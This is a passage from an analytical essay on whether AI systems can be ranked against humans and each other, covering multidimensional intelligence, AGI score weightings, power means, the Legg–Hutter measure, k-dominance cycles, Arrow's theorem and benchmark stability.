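The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) took a more radical view in *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. In the version on his website, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which people can't do. He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

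That prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one entity did everything better than we do, it would dominate us and would be smarter than us in a clear sense. Whether such an entity will exist is an empirical question.

Kevin Kelly doubts that an AI will beat people at every skill, because engineers face trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. But people are generalists too, so a machine doesn't have to beat every specialised machine to beat them. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed. Newer AI models can beat much older ones on almost every test because they use far more computing power and training data.

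Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues mocked this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody published on 1 April 2017, a few weeks before Kevin Kelly's essay. They offer seven "proofs" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Any future machine will supposedly be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

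A cargo ship is larger than a person, so a comparison can be meaningful even when it involves many dimensions. Dominance is enough to explain this case, because the ship is longer, heavier and bulkier. An elephant and a giraffe are a better test of whether dominance is required. The giraffe is taller, yet almost everyone would say the elephant is larger.

Size is easier to compare than intelligence, though. Length, weight and volume have agreed units and a true zero, and they usually rise together. Component skills have no common unit, and the skills of people and machines can differ much more than the proportions of an elephant and a giraffe. Kevin Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, which is a good reason to distrust charts that show it as a single rising line. But it doesn't follow that nothing could be smarter than humans.

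### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful argument from the same premise. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. They object to a single scale on the grounds that any weighting of tasks is arbitrary. This objection applies to A and B, because their order depends on the weights.

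The objection still allows many other rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost all plausible measures of overall capability agreed that one agent was more capable than another, we could rank the two without choosing one measure as correct.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that an obvious error doesn't disprove outstanding general ability. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways people don't notice. Some critics concluded that such programs had not really learned what the objects were, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs respond consistently to patterns people can't see. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle looks ridiculous, but optical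 illusions fool people too, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

An error is still evidence about the skill involved, and the number and range of errors matter. A system that failed at many everyday tasks would do badly on any reasonable aggregate score, but one that failed only on doctored photographs might do very well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about successes. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities, because doing well on such puzzles may not go with having other skills in machines, even if it does in people.

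Someone defining superintelligence can choose to require dominance. Dorr and colleagues describe a similar technical usage in logic, where "at least as strong as" sometimes means "entails". Many pairs of statements are then unranked, because neither entails the other, but this is weak evidence about the ordinary meaning of "stronger". Requiring dominance is useful because it supports inferences about every listed skill. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. If they are right, a machine could outperform people at science, business and war and never meet the definition.

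## Turning an uneven profile into one score

An aggregate score can rank two agents even when each is better than the other at some skills. To calculate the score, an evaluator has to put the skills on a common scale, weight each one, and decide how much strength in one skill can compensate for weakness in another. Changing any of these choices can reverse their ranking.

### Choosing a common scale

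Test results come in percentages, seconds, chess ratings and dollars, so testers have to convert them to a common scale before averaging. Even when every score runs from 0 to 100, testers have to decide what 100 stands for, and their choice can change the ranking. Suppose agent A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests, and agent B scores 65 on each. A leads on the plain average, 70 to 65. Now suppose the testers report each score as a percentage of a typical adult's score, which is 100 on the first two tests and 65 on the third. A's third score becomes about 46 and B's becomes 100, so B leads by 76.7 to 75.4.

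The Hendrycks scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that far exceeds that level in mathematics gets no extra credit that could offset a poor memory.

Scores also depend on test conditions. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. Most tests would record only the 70%. Reynolds suggests also measuring whether a profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the model remembers what it was taught in an earlier session, and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

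### Choosing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AGI score that takes the plain average across ten abilities. The table shows the ability scores that make up the totals for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and an alternative set of weights from Reynolds.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 12% |
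| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | 14% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| **Total, equal weights** | 27% | 57% | |
| **Total, Reynolds's weights** | 30% | 64% | |

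GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights affect how far GPT-5 seems to be from human level. If each weight can range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds objects that equal weighting isn't neutral, because treating every ability as equally important is a strong claim. Reynolds's alternative weights, offered only as an illustration, favour abilities that correlate strongly with general intelligence in people, adjusted for how much other abilities depend on them. Reynolds recommends publishing the totals from both weightings, along with a range.

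These weights don't fix the problem Reynolds starts from. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent, and objects that equal weights penalize this failure no more than slowness. But the alternative weights give storing memories only 7%, so failing at it completely lowers the score less than it would under equal weights. In a weighted average, total failure at a skill can't lower the score by more than that skill's weight. If a skill is indispensable, the formula has to limit how much other skills can make up for lacking it.

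There don't seem to be any AGI scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* also relied on GPT-5's score of 57%, which is a poor guide to current systems.

The paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory behind the ten abilities doesn't determine how to weight or combine them. No ability's score can exceed 100%, so with any positive weights, a total of 100% requires full marks on all ten. To count as AGI on this definition, a system must therefore match the well-educated adult on every ability, which is weak dominance. The choice of weights affects only totals below 100%, which measure how close a system has come.

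### Choosing how much compensation to allow

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading". A system could score 90% overall and 0% on storing memories, in which case it would have a form of amnesia. The power mean is a family of averages that can penalise this kind of weakness lightly or severely. For an agent with scores s₁ to s_d on d skills, it is

M_p = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s_dᵖ) / d]^(1/p).

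The exponent p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the dth root of the product of the d scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the agent's lowest score.

B scores 65 on every skill, so its power mean is 65 for every exponent p. A's power mean depends heavily on p. The last column of the table shows roughly how many extra points A would need on the first skill to make up for losing one point on the third.

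| Exponent | Name | A | B | Points needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 66.4 | 65 | 1.7 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 62.4 | 65 | 3 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 54 | 65 | 9 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 30 | 65 | No number is enough |

A ranks first when the exponent is above about 0.32, and B does below that. Under the geometric mean, a percentage gain in one score cancels an equal percentage loss in another. A's third score is a third of its first, so a point on the third counts three times as much as a point on the first.

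The geometric mean also avoids the earlier problem with adult scores. Dividing everyone's third score by 65% multiplies both agents' geometric means by the same factor, so B stays ahead. But the ranking can depend on where the scale puts zero. Suppose the third test consists of true-or-false questions, and A knows 30% of the answers while B knows 65%. If they guess the rest, A will get about 65% right and B about 82.5%. A wins by 80.7 to 70.4 on these raw results, but B wins by 65 to 62.4 if the testers correct for guessing.

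An agent that scores zero on any skill has a geometric mean of zero, however good it is at everything else. The geometric mean therefore can't distinguish an agent that scores (90, 90, 0) from one that scores (10, 10, 0), although the first dominates the second. The minimum has the same fault even without zeros, because it gives (90, 90, 30) and (95, 95, 30) the same score.

### A score that penalises weakness

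*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 for exponents from 1 to −1, then averages the results. Its starting total for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published figure.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because the areas depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. Similarly, the weakest component often limits a complex machine, and people with extreme imbalances between their abilities tend to have trouble functioning. On this view, a plain average rewards specialized systems and makes progress towards AGI look faster than it is.

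Penalising imbalance on the grounds that skills depend on each other can count the same defect twice. If a poor working memory makes a system reason badly, its reasoning score should already be lower. This objection is weaker for long-term memory, because a short reasoning test may never require the system to remember anything from last week.

Fourati's figures also depend on how zero scores are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which would make its geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The geometric mean of 16% in the table comes from using a millionth of full marks. A billionth would give about 8%, and 1% would give about 39%. Using 1% would also raise the average over all exponents from 24% to about 36%, and a 12-point gain seems too large for remembering one thing in a hundred.

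Fourati checks the new scores against results on difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the model's new score of 24% than to its 58%. GPT-4's new score of 7% is close to the 6% it got on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems. But a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, and the 58% would have looked like the better match if the puzzles had been easier. Two models, each compared with a different benchmark, are also too few to test a formula.

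A strict formula can also give absurd results for people. A deaf adult who gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on auditory processing has a plain average of 90%, but a geometric mean and a minimum of zero, the same as an agent that can do nothing. Giving hearing a smaller weight wouldn't help, because a zero with any positive weight makes the weighted geometric mean zero. Most people would think deafness limits someone's general intelligence far less than being unable to form memories, but a power mean with equal weights lowers the score equally for both.

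How much one skill makes up for another is partly a question of fact, and it varies between skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, so that its working memory partly replaces long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. So working memory compensates well for missing long-term memory on a task that takes an hour but badly on one that takes a month, and a single exponent can't represent both cases.

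The problem of where to divide skills comes up again. Fourati points out that the ten ability scores are themselves averages of narrower ones. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning because it did well at deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, even though it got zero for adapting to unstated rules. The geometric mean of its narrower reasoning scores is 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal weights. The same calculation reduces its auditory processing score from 60% to almost zero because it couldn't keep a rhythm, judge music or pick out the individual sounds in words. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. But penalising every weakness on a long enough list will give almost any agent, including most people, a score near zero.

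Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks that Google had reported for four models. Whether GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks higher depends on the exponent. GPT-5.1 scored higher on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and has the higher arithmetic mean, 58.2% to 56.5%. But Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%, mainly because of one test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%.

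A tiny difference between very low scores can have a large effect on the geometric mean. On a set of hard competition math problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude scored 1.6%. That difference could easily be luck, but it counts as much as a gap between 50% and 80% on another benchmark.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first at every exponent Fourati tried, with an average score of 67% over the range. It dominates its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not GPT-5.1, which beat it by a tenth of a point on one of the 17 benchmarks, a test of fixing software bugs. The choice of exponent hardly matters when one model leads this consistently, but it determines whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks higher. Fourati recommends publishing the whole curve because no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

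### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

So far, every set of weights has come from somebody's judgement about which skills matter. In 2007 Legg and Hutter tried to derive the weights from a general principle instead. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) writes their measure as a sum over all computable environments:

intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(μ) is the agent's expected reward in it. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The measure is a weighted sum, so success in some environments can fully compensate for failure in others.

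Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. Researchers use it mainly as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, treats intelligence as a continuum on this measure, with AGI and superintelligence as regions of it that don't need precise boundaries.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging agents across many environments but reject this justification. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they point out that people disagree about what counts as simple.

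The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language in which we measure a program's length. A difference of one bit can change which system leads. Suppose A's and B's three skills are three environments, and each environment takes a 10-bit program on one machine. The weights are equal, and A leads by 70 to 65. On another machine, the third environment takes only 9 bits, so it counts twice as much as either of the others. A's weighted average falls to 60, and B's is still 65.

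A well-known theorem shows that switching from one machine to another changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. This also limits the number of extra mistakes when predicting sequences. The theorem is much less helpful for ranking agents, because a difference of 10 bits can multiply a weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter showed how far this can go. AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. To give it a very low score, they proceed as follows:

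1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Construct an environment that gives no reward for ever after that action, and full reward for ever after any other first action.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has, say, 99.9% of the total weight.

On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001 out of 1, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. If only rewards up to some fixed time count, all policies tie on some machine.

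These machines are obviously contrived, so a natural response is to exclude them. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with a short program. But then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt to find a natural machine by working out which ones are easiest for others to imitate. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially good for prediction, it can't include machines that assign weights arbitrarily.

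A recent test gives some idea of how much the choice matters in practice. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a small language model as the reference machine and asks AI models to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical elements in order. A sequence is difficult if the reference model needs a long or unusual hint to continue it, or has to reason for a long time after getting the hint. Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty in bits and defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

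The next table shows a related figure, the difficulty at which a model's estimated success rate falls to one third, for two reference models.

| Model tested | Reference: Qwen3-14B | Reference: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 bits | 178 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 bits | 162 bits |
| GPT-5 nano | 131 bits | 131 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 bits | 97 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 bits | 125 bits |

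The first three models keep their order, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite swap places. The swap may be partly due to chance, because each reference model could verify only some of the sequences (51 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Phi-4), so the two columns use different sets of questions. The effect is still much milder than in Leike and Hutter's examples, because they could choose the worst possible machine, while roughly the same things are simple for two reference models trained on human writing.

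### Whether the units mean anything

Averaging scores treats a gain from 50 to 60 as equal to a gain from 80 to 90. This works for length, because ten centimetres is the same distance anywhere on a ruler, but it is hard to say what would make the two gains equal for capability. Critics of capability scales argue that we can usually learn only the order of the agents from a test, and that the scale's designer sets the distances between them.

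The choice of scale can change how fast AI seems to be improving. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, the gain was larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, the same as going from 10 minutes to 25. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first makes the newer model look like a historic leap.

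The problem affects rankings too, because the choice of units and the choice of compensation turn out to be the same choice. Taking the geometric mean of some scores gives the same ranking as converting them to logarithms and taking the plain average. Other exponents correspond to other conversions. We can therefore describe each choice by the score that an agent with equal skills, like B, would need to tie with A:

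- If we average percentages, it would need 70 on every skill.
- If we average logarithms, it would need 62.4.
- If we use the S-curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index to convert percentages into units of ability, and average those, it would need about 76.5.

B scores 65, so it beats A only on the second scale. If none of these scales is the right one for capability, there is also no right amount for strength in one skill to make up for weakness in another. Converting scores between these scales doesn't change whether one system dominates another.

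One reply is that a unit can get its meaning from what it predicts. Chess ratings work this way. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar claim for bits, because each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of searching blindly for the answer. This makes bits a good unit for the difficulty of a search, but it doesn't follow that an agent with twice as many bits is twice as intelligent. The ratios also change with the reference model. In the table above, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is about 2.0 times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one reference model and 1.4 times with the other.

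A score can be useful even if its units are arbitrary. Thermometers helped people predict when water would freeze long before physicists could say what a degree measured. In Hernández-Orallo's test, the difficulty of a sequence in bits predicts how often the twelve models continue it correctly, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities also correlate with their places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 0.76 for the ten models on both. These correlations are evidence that the score measures more than skill at one kind of puzzle, although the second is very uncertain with only ten models. Two of the twelve models are also much weaker than the rest, so almost any test would separate them from the others.

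Researchers could choose weights and exponents in the same way, by checking which combination best predicts how well systems do on work that wasn't used to set them. If a weak memory ruins most projects, a low exponent should predict better than a high one. Fourati's comparison with two benchmarks is a first step, but a real test would need many systems with complete profiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues have published only two. The best formula would also depend on the work. A score that predicts which system will write the best software may be a poor predictor of which will be the best tutor, so two buyers could correctly rank A and B differently.

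## Rules that tolerate some losses without using one score

Some rules let one system rank above another despite certain losses, without reducing their skills to a single score, but leave harder cases unranked. The simplest allows a fixed number of losses, which is one way to read Bostrom's "virtually all". Others require the ranking to stay the same across a range of weights, or use partial information about how large the differences are.

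### Allowing a fixed number of losses

We can say that one agent beats another if it trails on at most e of the d skills and leads on at least one. Database researchers call this k-dominance, where k = d − e is the number of skills on which the winner must at least tie. When e = 0, this is ordinary dominance. When e = 1, A (90, 90, 30) beats B (65, 65, 65).

As *K-Dominant Skyline Join Queries* (2017) points out, this rule can run in a circle. Three agents are enough when there are three skills and one permitted loss:

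| Agent | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on the first two skills, Y beats Z on the first and third, and Z beats X on the last two. A buyer who follows the rule can end up with a worse system. Starting with X, the buyer switches to Z, then to Y, and then to a new agent that scores (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and beats Y on the first two skills. Each new system beats the one it replaces on two skills, but the last is worse than X on all three.

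A circle, in which each agent beats the next and the last beats the first, needs a minimum number of agents. Suppose that m agents form a circle and that there is no skill on which all of them tie.

1. Choose a skill and follow the scores round the circle. If no agent trailed the next one on that skill, the scores would never rise. They also have to return to where they started, so they would all be equal, which we have ruled out. At least one agent therefore trails the next on that skill.
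2. This is true of every skill, so the circle contains at least d losses.
3. Each of the m comparisons contains at most e losses, so the circle contains at most m × e. Therefore m × e ≥ d.

With ten skills and one permitted loss, a circle needs at least ten agents. Ten are enough if the first agent has the scores (10, 9, 8, …, 1) and each later agent has the previous agent's scores with the first one moved to the end. Each agent then leads the next by one point on nine skills and trails by nine points on the other.

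The next table covers ten skills and also shows how many random pairs of agents the rule ranks, using the earlier model of two agents drawn from the same population. When any two skills have a correlation of 0.5, an agent is equally likely to lead on any number of skills from zero to ten, so each extra permitted loss adds the same number of ranked pairs.

| Permitted losses | Smallest circle | Pairs ranked, independent skills | Pairs ranked, correlation of 0.5 |
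|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10 agents | 2% | 36% |
| 2 | 5 agents | 11% | 55% |
| 3 | 4 agents | 34% | 73% |
| 4 | 3 agents | 75% | 91% |

With five permitted losses, two agents that each lead on five skills beat each other.

Even when a circle is possible, it may be unlikely. *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples* (2011) counts the smallest circles in random groups. With three agents, three independent skills and one permitted loss, the chance of a circle is 1 in 18. Between two parties, such as a machine and the best human performers, no circle can arise if the rule permits losses on fewer than half the skills.

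For definitions of superintelligence, a more serious problem is that the rule ignores the size of a loss. Ignoring size also allows circles. On any skill, the leads and losses round a circle must cancel out, so a circle with many leads and few losses must include some losses much larger than the typical lead. We could prevent circles by also requiring the winner to have a higher average, because averages can't keep falling all the way round, but then we would again need a common scale and weights.

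### Skills as voters

X, Y and Z reproduce a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. When three voters each rank three candidates, a majority can prefer the first candidate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Here the skills are the voters and the agents are the candidates.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose we want to rank three or more agents using only their order on each skill. Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

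- It gives a complete ranking without circles, whatever the orders on the separate skills.
- If one agent leads another on every skill, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two agents depends only on their order on each skill, not on any other agent.
- No single skill always decides the result.

Weymark's theorem, which supports the case for dominance, starts from similar conditions but allows unranked pairs. Majority voting fails Arrow's first condition because it can produce circles. The mean win rate, a common alternative, counts how often a model beats the others across all tasks. It never produces circles, but it fails the third condition.

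Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Three models rank in the order P, Q, R on four tasks, Q, R, P on three, and R, P, Q on two. If each model gets one win for every model it beats on each task, P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7. Suppose a fourth model, S, is then added that is worse than Q on all nine tasks but beats P on three. Q gains nine wins and P gains six, so Q leads by 19 to 16. The order of P and Q is unchanged on every task, and P still beats Q on six of the nine.

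Both problems occur in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined older language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On formal logic, they found the same pattern as in X, Y and Z:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

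Gordienko and colleagues compared language models on accuracy, response time and answer length, counting shorter times and answers as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. They found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also ranked the models by their average place on the three measures. On world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already on the list, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's. They found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

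These counts make circles sound more common than they are. The 22 models with complete results form 1,540 possible groups of three, so a search is likely to find a circle somewhere. When Gordienko and colleagues instead tested particular small sets of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orders. Many of these sets contained several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which makes a consistent ranking more likely. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent 81% of the time.

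One reason for this consistency is that models often lie along a line, for example from small to large, and each measure has a best point on that line, which can differ between measures, and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Of any three models, the middle one is then never last on any measure. Suppose a majority of measures rank the left-hand model above the middle one. Those measures must all rank the right-hand model last, so a majority also ranks the left-hand model above the right-hand one. This rules out a circle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left, and the same argument rules out the reverse circle. In the circle of X, Y and Z, by contrast, each agent is last on one skill.

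Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking for circles before publishing a ranking. If there are any, a tester can still look for one model that beats all the others, or for a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 data sets from the platform OpenML, 40 gave a complete ranking, another 21 had a model that beat every other, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

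### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that some combination of results will cause trouble, but not how much trouble to expect. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure how much in 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks. They defined diversity as how much the order of the models differs from task to task, from 0 for identical orders to 1 for orders that look random. They then searched for the irrelevant changes that would change the final ranking the most.

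For the eleven benchmarks based on win rates, the change was adding weaker models to check whether the top 20% stayed in the same order. For the seven based on average scores, the change was replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every model's lead on the task by the same proportion without changing the expected order, so it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight.

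More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those based on win rates, though Zhang and Hardt had to fill in some missing scores for the win-rate benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and a model could move at most a third of the way up or down the table. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move up to 86% of the way.

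These are worst cases, so an ordinary new model or a modest change of weights would usually do less damage. For average scores, the trade-off is also partly arithmetic, because diverse tasks produce more pairs of systems with crossing profiles, and only those pairs can change order when the weights change. A low-diversity benchmark is stable because its tasks mostly repeat each other, so it is not much use for learning about different skills.

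Other researchers have borrowed more from voting theory. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the average score with voting rules, and *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a few tests that represent a larger set. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training a model on a benchmark's own data as a way of manipulating the vote. A developer can raise a model's average by widening its lead on a task it already wins, but gains nothing by doing so under a rule that uses only how the models rank on each task.

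### Agreement over a range of weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits for them. One agent then beats another if it has the higher weighted average under every permitted set of weights. If each of the three skills must count for between 25% and 40%, the third skill's weight stays below 5/12, the weight at which A and B tie. A therefore leads under every permitted weighting, by between 1 and 10 points.

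This rule can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each weighting gives a consistent ranking, so if every weighting in the range puts A above B and B above C, every weighting also puts A above C. A wider range makes the rule more cautious. If the range contains a single weighting, the rule is an ordinary weighted average, and if it contains every possible weighting, the rule is weak dominance, apart from how it treats ties.

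A tester might instead report the share of possible weightings that favours each agent. If every way of dividing the weight among the three skills is equally likely, the third skill gets less than 5/12 with probability 1 − (7/12)², so A leads B on about 66% of weightings. This is a share of possible weightings, not a 66% chance that A is more capable. It also doesn't show that 66% of users would prefer A, or that A would do better on 66% of tasks, because real users and tasks don't spread their weights evenly.

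"Equally likely" can also mean different things. If we choose the third skill's weight evenly between 0 and 1 and split the rest equally between the other two, A leads on only 42% of weightings. A's share also depends on how we divide the skills, even when the agents stay the same. If we split the first skill into two parts and give each agent its old score on both, A's share rises from 66% to 80%. If we split the third skill this way instead, it falls to 38%.

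Ranking each pair of agents by which one leads under most weightings can produce a cycle again. X beats Y whenever the third skill's weight is below a third, which is true of about 56% of weightings. Likewise, Y beats Z on 56% and Z beats X on 56%. A majority of weightings can therefore be as inconsistent as a majority of skills. A percentage is most useful for describing how sensitive a comparison is to the weights, reported together with the weight at which the order changes.

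Keeping many weightings open also makes it harder to get reliable scores from a reused benchmark. Developers often test a model on a benchmark and adjust it based on the result, so later scores partly reflect luck with those particular questions. A leaderboard that reports only new records limits this problem, because developers learn very little from most submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection weakens when users can choose the weights, because many more submissions then set a record under some weighting. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of skills.

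Allouah and Duchi demonstrated this with an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of systems, each of which picked one of two models at random to answer each question, then combined the ones the leaderboard reported as successful. When the leaderboard showed only new records on the average score, the final system falsely appeared to be the best in 49% of trials. When it showed the full profile of every system that no earlier submission dominated, the final system did so in 95%. The attack was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often normal development has the same effect. But publishing profiles instead of a single score gives developers more to overfit to.

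### Using partial information about differences

Weights assume that we can compare a point on one skill with a point on another. Generalized stochastic dominance doesn't need this. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, developed it to compare classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, using several measures of quality on many data sets. It has three inputs:

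- **Order.** One result is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every measure.
- **Differences.** On measures where the size of a gap means something, some improvements are at least as large as others. For measures that give only an order, such as "fast, medium, slow", the method doesn't treat the steps as equal.
- **Results.** The method uses each classifier's results on a sample of data sets, which it treats as draws from the same population.

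A utility function fits these inputs if it assigns higher numbers to better results and larger increases to larger improvements. One classifier dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits.

For example, suppose that agent J scores 90 and 40 on two tasks that test the same skill, and agent K scores 60 on both. If only the order of scores matters, neither agent dominates the other, because someone might care mainly about avoiding scores below 60. But if the differences between scores are also meaningful, every utility function that fits them must value J's 30-point lead on the first task more than its 20-point deficit on the second, so J dominates K.

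To check for dominance, a computer finds the utility function least favourable to J by solving a linear program, a routine type of optimisation problem. If J isn't behind even under that function, it dominates. To test whether the result could be luck, Jansen and colleagues pool the two classifiers' results, divide them at random many times, and see how often a random division favours one side as strongly as the real results do.

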